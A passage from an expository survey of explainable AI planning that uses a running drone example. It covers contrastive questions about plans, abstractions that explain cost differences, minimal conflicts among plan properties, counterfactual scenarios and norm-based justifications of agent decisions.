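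Someone who asks why a plan takes so long may not have a particular alternative in mind, since any shorter plan would do. The program can set a time limit shorter than the current plan, run the planner again, and adjust the limit based on the result. Sarwar's tool chooses each limit by bisection, which halves the remaining range of possible limits at each attempt.

When a planner finds no plan for a hybrid system, one may still exist. Sarwar therefore also runs such problems through dReach, a verification program that performs bounded reachability analysis. It checks whether any of the ways the system could develop within a fixed number of discrete steps and a fixed length of time reaches the goal. It allows a small numerical error δ, which Sarwar sets to 0.01. If dReach finds the goal unreachable, no plan exists within those bounds, but if it finds the goal reachable, that may hold only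 for a slightly altered version of the system.

A plan with more steps than the bounds allow may still exist. Sometimes a separate argument rules this out. For example, the drone has 11 units and uses at least 2 on every leg, so it can fly at most five legs, and a check of all flights with up to five legs is conclusive. A car that can speed up and slow down any number of times has no such limit, so a user may learn only that no plan exists up to a certain length.

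### What makes the alternative more expensive

A hypothetical plan shows how much worse the foil makes the plan, but not always why. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver who must deliver meat to town *b* and cereals to town *c*. The drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to *b* and 10 to *c*, and the drive between the towns takes 15. The meat spoils after 22 minutes unless it is in the refrigerated truck. The best plan uses that truck and goes to *c* first, which takes 10 + 15 = 25 minutes. If the user insists on the ordinary truck, the planner sends it to *b* first, and the trip takes 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. The user can see that the route has changed and takes 10 minutes longer, but not that the meat would have spoiled on the original route in the ordinary truck.

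Krarup and colleagues look for a more helpful explanation of the longer trip than the user's insistence on the ordinary truck. They simplify the original problem and the restricted problem in the same way until the best plans for both are equally good. If the meat never spoiled, for example, the ordinary truck could go to *c* first as well, and both plans would take 25 minutes. The spoiling of the meat was therefore a cause of the difference.

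Krarup and colleagues call a simplification of the problem an abstraction. It keeps every plan for the original problem valid and can make new plans possible. They define four kinds: removing a type of fact from the model entirely, removing it only from the conditions of actions, letting an action take any length of time, and letting a scheduled event, such as the meat spoiling, happen at any time.

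Several simplifications may remove the difference, and some do so by changing the problem beyond recognition. In a second paper on the method, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, define two measures for comparing them. Let M(π) be the cost of a plan π, and let D(π₁, π₂) = |M(π₁) − M(π₂)| be the difference in cost between two plans. The plan for the original problem is π, and the plan for the restricted problem is πᶜ. After a simplification α, the corresponding plans are π_α and πᶜ_α. Then

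Convergence = 1 − D(π_α, πᶜ_α) / D(π, πᶜ)

Perturbation = D(π, π_α) / M(π)

Convergence is the share of the cost difference that the simplification removes. Perturbation is the proportional change in the original plan's cost. Ideally, convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0, so the foil costs the same as the original plan and the original plan's cost does not change. Krarup and colleagues base their preference for low perturbation on a 2026 study of how people explain cost differences.

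For the drone with 12 units of battery, π costs 10 and πᶜ costs 12, so D(π, πᶜ) = 2. Here are some possible simplifications:

| Simplification | Cost of original plan | Cost of plan avoiding the school | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Going round the school costs 4 | 10 | 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Going round the school costs 3 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Going round the school costs nothing | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.3 |
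| The drone need not photograph C | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the detour cost 3, like the crossing, the drone could avoid the school at no extra cost, so the operator can conclude that the detour's length accounts for the whole difference in cost between the plans. Setting its cost to 4 removes only half the difference. Making the detour free also removes the difference, but the original plan then switches to the detour too and becomes 3 units cheaper, so the comparison is no longer about the operator's original problem. The 2024 paper's operation on durations works in a similar way, because it lets the planner choose any duration and does not look for the smallest change that would make the two plans equal.

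The convergence figure is harder to interpret when the foil is impossible. There is then no plan πᶜ, so Krarup and colleagues set D(π, πᶜ) to M(π) + γ, where γ is a large penalty. With 11 units of battery and γ = 90, the original difference is 100. Setting the detour's cost to 4 gives a lawful tour that uses exactly 11 units, and the convergence is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. With one more unit of battery, the same change gave 0.5. A convergence of 1 still means the costs are equal, but values just below 1 depend on an arbitrary penalty.

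Even a simplification with ideal scores can make a strange explanation. For the delivery problem, the 2024 program examined 585 combinations of simplifications. Of these, 489 removed the difference, and 8 of those also left the original plan's cost unchanged. The first of the 8 removed all record of which goods were in which truck. In the resulting plan, the refrigerated truck stays at the depot and keeps the meat fresh from there, while the ordinary truck drives the meat to town. Another of the 8 concerned the meat spoiling after 22 minutes, and a user would learn far more from hearing about that. Equal costs show that a simplification removes an obstacle, but someone still has to judge whether the result makes sense.

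The search is also slow, because the planner must solve new problems for every combination. In 2024 Krarup and colleagues needed 20 seconds to find a first explanation for the delivery problem, but nearly three hours for a problem about planetary rovers. Their 2026 paper reduces the number of combinations. The program ignores the order in which it applies simplifications, and once a set of them removes the difference, it skips larger sets that contain it. The paper also argues for extending a combination only if the foil still costs more than the original plan. The printed algorithm instead extends some combinations that have already removed the difference, which is probably a slip.

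Krarup and colleagues then tried three ways of choosing which combination to test next. The fastest first tested the simplifications that changed the original plan's actions the least. On average it took 218 seconds to remove the difference, against 323 for a search that used the same shortcuts but went through the combinations in a fixed order. Finding a simplification that also had perturbation 0 took 327 seconds rather than 429, so someone questioning a plan interactively would still wait more than five minutes for that result. The tests used random constraints, and Krarup and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether people are satisfied with the explanations.

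### Does this explain the planner's choice?

Even if one accepts all these comparisons, one could object that they do not explain why the planner chose its plan. They show that crossing the school gives a better plan, but not how the planner came to choose that route. If a program picked tours at random and happened to pick this one, the operator would get the same explanation. The method seems to justify the plan after it has been made. In the preprint of their 2021 paper, Krarup and colleagues concede part of this. They say that because compilation works with any planner, the resulting explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process.

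Much of the objection is unconvincing given what the operator needs. To decide whether to accept the plan, they have to know whether the alternatives are possible and what each would cost, and the planner's heuristic values did not provide that information.

If the planner is optimal, the comparison also helps explain the planner's choice. An optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest possible cost, whatever order it searches in. If the way round the school had had the lowest cost, the planner would have returned it. The plan's lower cost is therefore both an advantage and a reason why the planner returned it rather than a higher-cost plan.

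Comparing costs cannot explain why the planner chose one of two equally good plans. For example, the operator might ask why the drone flies H–A–B–C–H rather than H–C–B–A–H, when both plans cost 10. Only the details of the search, such as the order in which the planner tries actions, could explain the choice. Most operators only need to know that either plan would have worked.

The objection is stronger when the planner is not optimal. Many planners return the best plan they can find in the time available, and a constraint can help them find a better one by ruling out unpromising parts of the search. In the 2021 tests, many of the constraints on harder problems led to better plans than the original. In a problem about moving and stacking crates, the constraint from one randomly generated question shortened the plan from about 256 time units to about 171. In such cases the comparison cannot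 justify the original plan, because it proves that the planner missed a better one. Krarup and colleagues recommend telling the user this and showing where the improvement comes from. Someone would have to examine the search to find out why the planner missed the better plan.

A hypothetical plan that uses more resources is weaker evidence. It shows that the foil is possible with those resources, but another plan may satisfy it with fewer. Suppose the drone has 14 units of battery and the operator forbids the crossing. A non-optimal planner might send the drone to B and back, then to C and back, using all 14 units. The operator would conclude that avoiding the school takes 4 extra units, when it takes only 2. This error would also affect the search for causes, since a possible cause could appear to explain three quarters of the difference rather than half.

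The 2026 paper includes a partial safeguard. The original plan remains valid after any simplification, so the planner can limit its search to plans with the same or lower cost, and the program can use the original plan if the search finds nothing. This prevents a simplification from appearing to raise the cost of solving the problem, but it does not guarantee that the planner finds the lowest-cost plan.

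The operator can also ask further questions, such as why the drone on the 14-unit tour does not fly from B to C round the school. The program would then require that leg, and the only flight that includes it and returns home on 14 units of battery is the 12-unit loop. The operator would learn how much battery it really takes to avoid the school, but only because they knew which question to ask.

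## When tasks and rules cannot all be met

When the battery holds 11 units and the operator forbids the crossing, there is no hypothetical plan to compare with the original. The operator could ask what happens if the drone skips one photograph or another, but each question takes another run of the planner, and they might well begin with photograph A, even though skipping it makes no difference. Knowing which of their requirements conflict would help them more.

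### Plan properties and minimal conflicts

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) describes plans by their properties, which are yes-or-no features such as "photographs site B", "avoids the school" or "uses at most 10 units of battery". Let Π be the set of all plans for a problem. For the drone, Π contains all flights that end at H and stay within the battery's capacity. A property p entails a property q if every plan in Π that has p also has q. p rules out q if no plan in Π has both.

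These relations depend on the planning problem as well as on the meaning of the words. With 11 units of battery, every plan that photographs both B and C flies over the school, although the task does not by definition require this. With 12 units, at least one plan photographs both sites and avoids the school.

A minimal conflict is a set of properties that no plan in Π has together, although any smaller part of the set can be had. The drone needs at least this much battery for each of the following combinations, including the flight home:

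| Required properties | Least battery | Possible with 11 units? |
|---|---|---|
| photograph B, photograph C, avoid the school | 12 | no |
| photograph B, photograph C | 10 | yes |
| photograph B, avoid the school | 8 | yes |
| photograph C, avoid the school | 6 | yes |
| photograph A, photograph C, avoid the school | 10 | yes |

"Photograph B", "photograph C" and "avoid the school" therefore form a minimal conflict. The drone passes site A on the way to B, so photographing A is not part of the conflict, and giving up that photograph would not resolve it.

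One conflict can be used to answer several questions. If the operator asks why the drone does not avoid the school, the answer is that it would have to miss B or C. If they ask why a flight to B that follows the rules does not also visit C, the answer is that the drone would have to fly over the school to reach both.

A requirement can also be impossible on its own. Suppose the operator adds a site D, 6 units from H and connected only to H. The round trip takes 12 units, so "photograph D" is a minimal conflict with a single member, and relaxing the other requirements would not help. Extra battery use is a different problem, because the requirements can still all be met. With 12 units of battery, the drone can take the two photographs and obey the ban, but it uses 12 units rather than 10. If the operator objects to the extra use, they can add the property "uses at most 10 units", which forms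 a minimal conflict with the two photographs and the ban.

To make the problem solvable, the operator has to drop at least one property from every minimal conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) defines a minimal correction set as a set of properties whose removal makes the problem solvable, when removing only part of the set would not. The drone has three such sets, each with one property: the photograph of B, the photograph of C, and the ban. The choice between them depends on priorities, which the conflict does not show.

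Eifler and colleagues see an advantage in explaining through conflicts rather than by comparing two plans. A hypothetical plan may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the user's question, for example because a poor planner sends the drone on a needlessly long tour. A conflict holds for every possible alternative, however efficient the planner's plans are, as long as the planner can prove when no plan exists.

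### Finding every conflict

The method in the first paper by Eifler and colleagues runs a planner on one set of properties after another. It can start with the full set and work downwards. If no plan satisfies a set, the program tests each smaller set made by removing one property. If a plan does satisfy the set, the program doesn't test its subsets, because the same plan satisfies them too. An impossible set is a minimal conflict if removing any one property makes it possible.

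For the drone, no plan can take all three photographs and obey the ban. Of the four sets of three properties, only the one without A is also impossible. The program doesn't need to test the three pairs in that set, because each pair is also part of a larger set for which the planner has already found a plan. Five runs of the planner are therefore enough, although four properties have 16 subsets. The program can also start with the empty set and work upwards, which is better when few properties can be met together, but here it would have to test nearly all 16 subsets.

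Each added property doubles the number of subsets and, in the worst case, the number of planner runs. The list of conflicts can also grow exponentially, however efficient the search is. If any 10 of 20 properties can be satisfied together but no 11 can, every set of 11 is a minimal conflict, and there are 167,960 such sets.

Shortcuts help when the list is manageable. The planner learns to recognise dead ends, and the program passes this knowledge on to later runs. A drone at C with 2 units left cannot get home, whatever photographs the operator wants. Other dead ends depend on the properties being tested. A drone at B with 7 units left is stuck if it must still photograph C lawfully, but not if the operator has dropped that task. When the program works downwards by removing properties, it keeps only the knowledge that is still valid.

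*Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) replaces the many planner runs with a single search. One version, symbolic search, finds all states reachable within the budget and stores them in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that can represent a very large set of states. The program then tests a set of properties by checking whether the diagram contains a suitable state.

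The other version keeps a list of the largest sets of properties it has achieved, and abandons a state if an optimistic estimate shows that continuing from it cannot add to the list. For the drone, the final list has three entries: all three photographs, A and B with the ban, and A and C with the ban. For each entry, a conflict must contain at least one property that the entry lacks, so here it must contain the ban, C and B. The paper instead describes this last step as adding one property to each entry and keeping the smallest results. For the drone that would return all four properties, so the wording is probably a slip.

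The second paper also allows properties written in linear temporal logic. The program turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a plan step by step and tracks whether the formula can still be satisfied. It then adds the automaton's state to the planning problem, together with a fact that is true at the end if the plan satisfies the formula. The search then treats this fact like any other goal. The automaton has to keep running after a plan violates the formula, because the plan may still have other properties of interest.

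This allows conflicts about order. Suppose the operator wants a photograph of A, B photographed before C, and C before A. The drone would need 14 units to visit the sites in that order, even across the school, so the three wishes conflict. If the operator drops any one of them, the 10-unit loop in one direction or the other is enough. (A flight that never photographs A counts as keeping "C before A".)

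The tests used 1,517 problems from planning competitions, all with fewer than 32 goals. Eifler and colleagues set the budget at a quarter, half or three quarters of the cost of the best known plan, and allowed 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem. The table shows for how many problems each method found every minimal conflict:

| Budget | Best method with repeated planner runs | Single search with pruning | Symbolic search |
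|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,026 | 1,189 | 1,152 |
| 50% | 714 | 917 | 866 |
| 75% | 580 | 745 | 727 |

A larger budget makes more states reachable and the analysis harder. It also affects whether learning from dead ends helps. In the upward search, this learning raised the number of solved problems from 963 to 1,026 with the smallest budget but lowered it from 580 to 522 with the largest.

Temporal properties are harder still. In a domain about stacking blocks, symbolic search completed the analysis for 10 problems with two such properties, 7 with three and only 2 with four. But in a domain about buying goods at markets, it completed 8 problems with ten properties. Eifler and colleagues say the analysis is practical for about four or five temporal properties, sometimes more, which is fewer than an operator with a page of rules would have.

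### Is the full list any use?

A complete list of conflicts could overwhelm the operator on some problems but not on others. With the largest budget, the average number of conflicts was below 10 in 29 of the 42 domains with results. But one problem about a robot carrying balls between rooms had 3,060 conflicts with the smallest budget. The averages cover only problems that the program finished, which were probably the easier ones, so they may make the method look better than it is.

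*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a tool that shows the operator only the conflicts relevant to a question, instead of the whole list. Its example has two trucks, five packages and 11 properties, which produce 10 minimal conflicts. Only two of these involve the blue truck visiting the café, so a user who asks why it does not go there can ignore the other eight. The tool also considers only properties that the current plan has, since a user loses nothing by giving up a property the plan lacks. If no plan can meet all the user's demands, the user can ask why, and the tool lists the minimal conflicts among those demands. Eifler and Hoffmann first tried the tool with six planning researchers from their own group, too few to show whether these explanations are enough.

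More specific questions also get shorter answers. In the first paper, Eifler and colleagues generated random questions about why a plan did not achieve certain goals. For questions about five goals, the average answer contained fewer than 7 conflicts in all but three domains.

Some long lists of conflicts have a short summary. In a card game with four suits, the program found four conflicts, one for each combination of three suits. A person would say that the player can finish at most two suits. Eifler and colleagues expect that a program could detect such symmetries, but leave this to future work.

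RADAR-X, a decision aid for emergency planning, looks for conflicts only within the user's own suggestion, so it needs no general list. In *RADAR-X*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a fire chief who wants to deploy both small and big engines, post on social media and address the press. In the system's model, deploying the small engines rules out deploying the big ones afterwards, and posting on social media rules out a separate address to the press. RADAR-X can show these two pairs and let the chief choose one action from each. It can also offer the largest combinations that would work, or return a plan that keeps as much of the suggestion as possible. The last option saves the chief some effort but leaves the choice to the program.

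I would give more weight to the computing time than to the length of the list.

*Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, 2024) says that computing every conflict exactly is feasible only for relatively small problems. It therefore considers only plans that stay close to a machine-learned policy, for example by departing from it in at most r actions. If the program finds a plan for a set of properties, the set is possible, but a reported conflict may be wrong because a plan further from the policy might still satisfy the set.

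The paper also claims that every conflict found this way is part of a real one, but this is false in the drone example. If the policy only flies the drone to C and back, and r is 0, the program reports that photographing A is impossible, even though that task is not part of any real conflict. Such an answer therefore means only that the task is impossible without departing further from the usual course.

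### What would have to change

The operator can see from the conflict what they cannot have together, but not why. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, explain a conflict by finding a minimal relaxation of the resource and time limits that would remove the conflict, as in "if the deadline was 1 hour later, it would work". For the drone, one more unit of battery is enough, so adding two would not be minimal.

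There may be several minimal relaxations. If the ban applies only until 4 pm and a client wants the photographs by 3.30, the operator could fit a bigger battery or ask the client to wait. Eifler and colleagues report algorithms that can in theory be exponentially faster than a baseline, and their experiments confirm the advantage. In the neighbouring field of constraint solving, *Finding counterfactual explanations through constraint relaxations* (Dev Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, 2022) similarly aims to show users how to change their constraints rather than which ones to remove.

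Other work allows changes to the rest of the problem. An early example is *Coming up with good excuses* by Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010). According to Eifler and colleagues, it identifies minimal changes to the model that make an unsolvable problem solvable. The survey *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) points out that such changes are often acceptable in practice, because the stated starting point, goals and actions are not always fixed.

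In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) define the task more generally. The user supplies a planning problem, a temporal formula and the kind of change they would accept, which can be to the starting state, the goal or the conditions of actions. A counterfactual scenario is the problem produced by making the fewest single edits needed for at least one plan to satisfy the formula. In their example, a delivery driver is at the coffee shop, the truck is at the depot, and the driver cannot walk between them, so no plan exists. If the driver starts at the depot instead, there is a plan.

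The drone's problem has a similar solution. If the operator carries it to A and launches it there, it can fly to B, then around the school to C, and then home, using 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 units. It can then take all three photographs on its existing battery without breaking the rule.

The smallest edit is not always sensible, though. The model records which photographs the drone has taken, so a single edit can mark the photograph of B as already taken. The drone can then lawfully fly to A and C in 10 units, which formally solves the problem. Gigante and colleagues let the user exclude such edits with plausibility conditions, such as that the drone starts without photographs.

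The number of edits also depends on how the model is written. If it stores the battery level in binary, going from 11 (1011) to 12 (1100) changes three digits, while going from 11 to 15 (1111) changes only one. The smallest change by this count would then be four extra units, even when one is enough. For quantities such as battery or time, it makes more sense to measure the change in the quantity's own units.

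Even a sensible change may not lead to the desired behaviour. With 12 units of battery, a plan that follows the rule exists, but a planner that keeps consumption low will still return the 10-unit loop across the school. Gigante and colleagues therefore define a stricter scenario, in which the changed problem has at least one plan and all its plans satisfy the formula. If some plans still break the rule, the operator has to enforce it as well as enlarge the battery.

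Gigante and colleagues prove that deciding whether a scenario exists within a given number of edits is mostly no harder, in the worst case, than deciding whether a plan exists. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that they are among the hardest that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. The possible exception is changing the conditions of actions so that all plans satisfy the formula. These results are weaker evidence that the approach is practical than Gigante and colleagues suggest, because the procedure in their proof for starting states goes through every permitted alternative, of which there can be exponentially many, and they report no implementation. Their results also cover only problems with finitely many states.

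### Where an unsolvable problem fails

For hybrid systems, Sarwar's thesis looks for the stage at which an impossible task fails. Its method, which also appears in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025), uses inevitable waypoints, which are regions the system must pass through in every valid plan. Each waypoint can serve as the goal of a smaller problem, and the explanation is a smaller problem that is also unsolvable.

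The method finds the waypoints by comparing possible routes to the goal and extracting their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of stages that occurs in the same order in every route. It then uses reachability analysis to test whether the system can get to each waypoint.

Suppose the leg between C and H is closed, and a drone with 8 units has to reach C without crossing the school and may land at C. Every route passes A and then B. The drone needs 2 units to reach A, 4 to reach B and 9 to reach C, so the task fails between B and C. The operator therefore only needs to look at the detour round the school.

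Landmarks are the counterpart of waypoints in planning for problems without continuous change. A landmark is a condition that every plan must make true at some point. An unsolvable problem has no plans from which to derive useful landmarks, so *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) takes them from a solvable, simplified version of the problem and uses them as intermediate goals for the original.

Waypoints are less informative when each requirement is easy to meet alone but they cannot all be met together. In the operator's original problem, some lawful routes visit B before C and others visit C before B, so the routes share only the start, one of the sites and the return to H. The drone can fly to any one site and back, so no single stage of the journey causes the failure, and the minimal conflict is the better explanation.

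## Justifying an action by the rules it keeps and breaks

With 11 units of battery, the drone has to skip the photograph of B, skip the photograph of C or break the ban on crossing the school. An operator who sees this conflict before take-off can choose among the three. Once in the air, the drone has to choose for itself, and the operator will later want to know why. Some agents can explain their choice by citing the rules they broke and the rules they would have broken by acting differently.

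### Obligation, prohibition and permission

An obligation is something the agent must do, a prohibition is something it must not do, and a permission is something it may do. The Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced in 2008, has a form for each:

- obl(photograph(A)): the drone must photograph A.
- ¬permitted(cross_school): the drone may not cross the school.
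- permitted(fly(H, A)): the drone may fly from H to A.

A rule can have conditions, and the word "normally" marks a rule that has exceptions. The operator could write that the drone normally may not cross the school, that it normally may cross it on a Sunday, and that the Sunday rule takes precedence.

In AOPL, an action is not permitted merely because no rule forbids it. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) therefore distinguishes actions that the rules explicitly permit, actions that they forbid, and "underspecified" actions, which they neither permit nor forbid. For example, the drone's flight from H to A is underspecified if no rule permits or forbids it.

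### Justification and cause

A causal explanation describes what produced an act, while a justification shows that the act was right by some standard, here the agent's rules. An act can have a justification that played no part in producing it. Suppose the drone photographs A and B, then turns back because its camera has jammed. The jammed camera caused the missing photograph of C, but the rules may well justify it, because turning back also kept the drone from crossing the school. Conversely, an error in the drone's map might explain a crossing without justifying it.

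The operator may need both the justification and the cause. The justification helps them decide whether to accept this flight. They need the cause to predict the next flight, because the same drone might cross the school once someone has repaired the camera.

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) aim for what Langley calls justified agency, in which an agent follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms. They assume that the agent has found and carried out the behaviour that violates its rules least. Under that assumption, the rules help cause the behaviour as well as justify it, just as low cost helps cause an optimal planner's choice of plan. If the agent chose its behaviour in some other way, the rules would only justify it.

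### A robot that can afford only one item

In one example, a person sends a robot to a shop for a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot has enough money for only one. It could take an item without paying, but it has a rule against doing so.

Kasenberg and colleagues write the rules in violation enumeration language (VEL), which extends LTL with statements about objects:

⟨o⟩ G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

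⟨o⟩ F (leave ∧ holding(o))

The upper formula forbids the robot from leaving the shop with an object it has not bought, and the lower one requires it to leave with the object. Because of the ⟨o⟩ in front, the violation of a rule is measured by the number of objects for which it fails, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one.

Each rule also has a weight and a priority. Among rules of equal priority, the agent minimises the weighted sum of the violations. It never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. The ban on stealing has the higher priority here, so the robot compares its options by the middle column of this table and uses the last column only to break ties.

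| What the robot does | Items stolen | Items not brought |
|---|---|---|
| buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| buys the watch and leaves | 0 | 1 |
| leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| buys the watch and steals the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| steals both | 2 | 0 |

Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and the robot buys the glasses.

The person can now ask why some statement φ is true of what the robot did. The system builds its answer in stages:

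1. It checks whether φ is true. If the person asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether φ could have been false. If the person asks why the robot didn't buy everything, the robot replies that this was impossible.
3. Otherwise it constructs an alternative trajectory in which φ is false, and compares the two trajectories by the rules they violate.

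Suppose the person asks why the robot did not leave the shop with everything. In the alternative trajectory, the robot picks up both items, buys the watch and leaves. It steals only the glasses, because this is the least bad way to bring everything. The robot replies that it could have done this but would have broken more important rules. If the person asks further, it lists the actions, names the unpaid glasses as the violation, and says that leaving with them is worse than leaving without the watch.

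If the person asks why the robot bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. If asked how, it describes buying the watch. The person learns that the two purchases were equally good under the rules.

The robot has no reply for the case in which the alternative is better, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that its behaviour was optimal.

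Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, add evidence for each violation. They look for the smallest set of time-stamped facts that proves the violation whatever else was true. For the drone's crossing, the fact that it was over the school at step 3 is enough. To prove that it never photographed C, the system would need a fact for every step.

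The system uses translation rules to turn formulas into English, but these cover only "always" or "eventually" followed by a simple combination of facts. The duty to report a crossing, G(school → F report), is too complex for them. The method also requires a deterministic environment. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a planner that handles unlucky outcomes in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios, but Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should explain a bad result caused by bad luck.

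The study tested the explanations with 89 people, who each read five transcripts of conversations with the robot. The transcripts came in three versions: the system's own answers, the same answers with the formulas put into English word for word, and vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Participants rated how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, how well they understood its decisions, and how far they trusted it to obey norms. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each rating of understanding, and the system's own answers scored higher than both alternatives. The effect on trust was smaller. The system's answers scored higher than the word-for-word formulas (p = 0.004), but the difference from the vague answers was not significant (p = 0.060), although the paper reports its hypothesis about trust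 as confirmed. Participants only rated their own understanding and were not asked to predict what the robot would do in another shop.

### Changing the rules in conversation

A person who dislikes the robot's answer may want to change the rules. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user can do this in ordinary English. "You must not leave the store" adds a rule, and "you may leave the store" removes it.

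The user can also try out a change before adopting it. If they ask the robot to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything, it replies that it would have left the shop and broken no rules. The user can then say "make it so" to adopt the change, or drop it. The drone's operator could use this to find out safely what a new rule does before the next flight.

The system gives every new rule priority over the old ones, which is risky. If the user adds "you must leave the store while holding the glasses and the watch", the new rule outranks the ban on stealing, and a robot that can afford only one item would have to steal the other. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead show the user what it would do with the rule at different priorities and ask which they prefer. To guard against malicious users, they suggest letting only trusted people remove rules, or letting nobody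 remove certain moral rules.

New rules also apply to what the robot has already done. If the robot has left the shop and the user then forbids leaving it, the robot adds that rule to the list of rules it broke. This is reasonable in a conversation about what the rules should be, but it would be wrong in an inquiry into whether the robot had misbehaved.

Glaze and Inclezan avoid this by judging each action against the settings in force when the agent took it. In their system, a human controller changes the behaviour mode, which determines how the agent treats its rules. In Safe mode the agent favours actions that the rules explicitly permit, and in Normal mode it favours short plans. It never violates an obligation in either mode. In Risky mode it ignores the rules, though it doesn't try to break them.

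Glaze and Inclezan's example is a mining robot on a grid of nine locations, which has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. Safe mode also confines it to low-risk locations, while Normal mode allows medium-risk ones. In one scenario the robot needs 14 actions in Safe mode, 12 in Normal mode and 7 in Risky mode, where it breaks the required order by collecting the silver first. If the controller switches it from Safe to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7, it needs 10 actions. Glaze and Inclezan want policy makers to test their rules with such simulations, and have in mind emergencies such as rescues, where a controller might reasonably accept more risk.

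A complete explanation of why the robot took the silver first has to mention that a person had put it in Risky mode. A mode's definition can also have side effects. Safe mode prioritises maximising the percentage of actions that the rules explicitly permit over the length of the plan. Taken literally, this favours adding needless permitted moves to a plan that contains an underspecified one.

### Penalties as reasons

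*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, July 2026) also uses AOPL, but attaches a penalty to each rule. Breaking a rule adds its penalty to the plan's total, and the solver looks for the plan with the lowest total, so even a strict prohibition does not rule out a plan.

Their program schedules nurses for a hospital under twenty policies. One forbids understaffing a shift, with a penalty of 5 plus the number of missing nurses. Another requires each nurse's two weekly days off to be consecutive, with a penalty of 3. The other eighteen are individual nurses' preferences, each with a penalty of 3.

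The user picks a question from a template, such as why Zelda has Saturday 3 February 2024 off. The program turns the question into a constraint that forbids what the user asked about, as in the methods for contrastive questions, and runs the solver again. It then lists the policies that the new schedule violates as the reasons for the original decision. Zelda prefers her first day off to be a Saturday, and a schedule in which she works that Saturday incurs 3 points for violating this preference. The program therefore answers that "all possible schedules" without the day off would violate policies, and it names Zelda's preference.

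For Zelda this is correct, because the constraint directly contradicts her preference. In the other example, the user asks why Howard, who has no preferences, does not have the day shift on 8 February. To answer, the solver has to find out whether the other nurses' preferences leave room for him on that shift, but it does not finish the search. The program stops it once five seconds have passed without a new schedule, and treats the last schedule found as the best. In that schedule, Yanni works the night shift instead of the day shift she prefers. The program again answers that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, and gives Yanni's preference as the reason.

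The solver has not shown this, because it stopped before ruling out a schedule that gives Howard the day shift and violates no policies. If such a schedule exists, neither a policy nor Yanni's preference kept Howard off the day shift. The program adds a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but not that a schedule might violate none. Merhout and Inclezan defend the time limit as a realistic picture of how a manager would work. A manager who stopped looking after a while could honestly say "I found no better schedule", and the program should report its result in the same way.

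Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Converted from percentages into numbers of people, the answers were:

| | Zelda | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation makes sense | 9 | 9 |
| It makes sense, but only after rereading | 2 | 3 |
| It does not make sense | 1 | 0 |
| Understanding rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Too little information | 3 | 5 |
| The right amount | 8 | 7 |
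| Too much | 1 | 0 |

The survey had 12 participants and no other explanation for comparison, so it shows little more than that most readers could follow the sentences. It couldn't have revealed the problem with Howard's answer, because a false explanation can be clear. One participant did object to the note and wanted the explanation to include all the reasons for the decision.

### The drone with penalties

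Suppose the operator gives the drone a penalty of 3 for each missing photograph and either 5 or 2 for crossing the school. The drone must still return home on 11 units, and it uses as little battery as possible when penalties are equal. These are its best options:

| Flight | Battery | Total if crossing costs 5 | Total if crossing costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, across the school | 10 | 5 | 2 |
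| A and B, no crossing | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C, no crossing | 10 | 3 | 3 |

If the penalty for crossing the school is 5, the drone leaves out photograph C. Leaving out B would be just as good by the rules but use 2 more units of battery. If the penalty is 2, the drone crosses the school and takes all three photographs.

Suppose the operator asks the drone why it left out C. The program runs again with a photograph of C required, and the best flight then goes to A and C, violating only the requirement to photograph B. Missing B is no worse than missing C, so the drone made its original choice based on battery. If the program only listed the violations in the new plan, as Merhout and Inclezan do, it would wrongly give the missing photograph of B as the reason. This problem did not arise in the nurses' case because the original schedule violated nothing. When every plan violates something, the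 program has to compare the totals, as the shopping robot does when it reports a tie.

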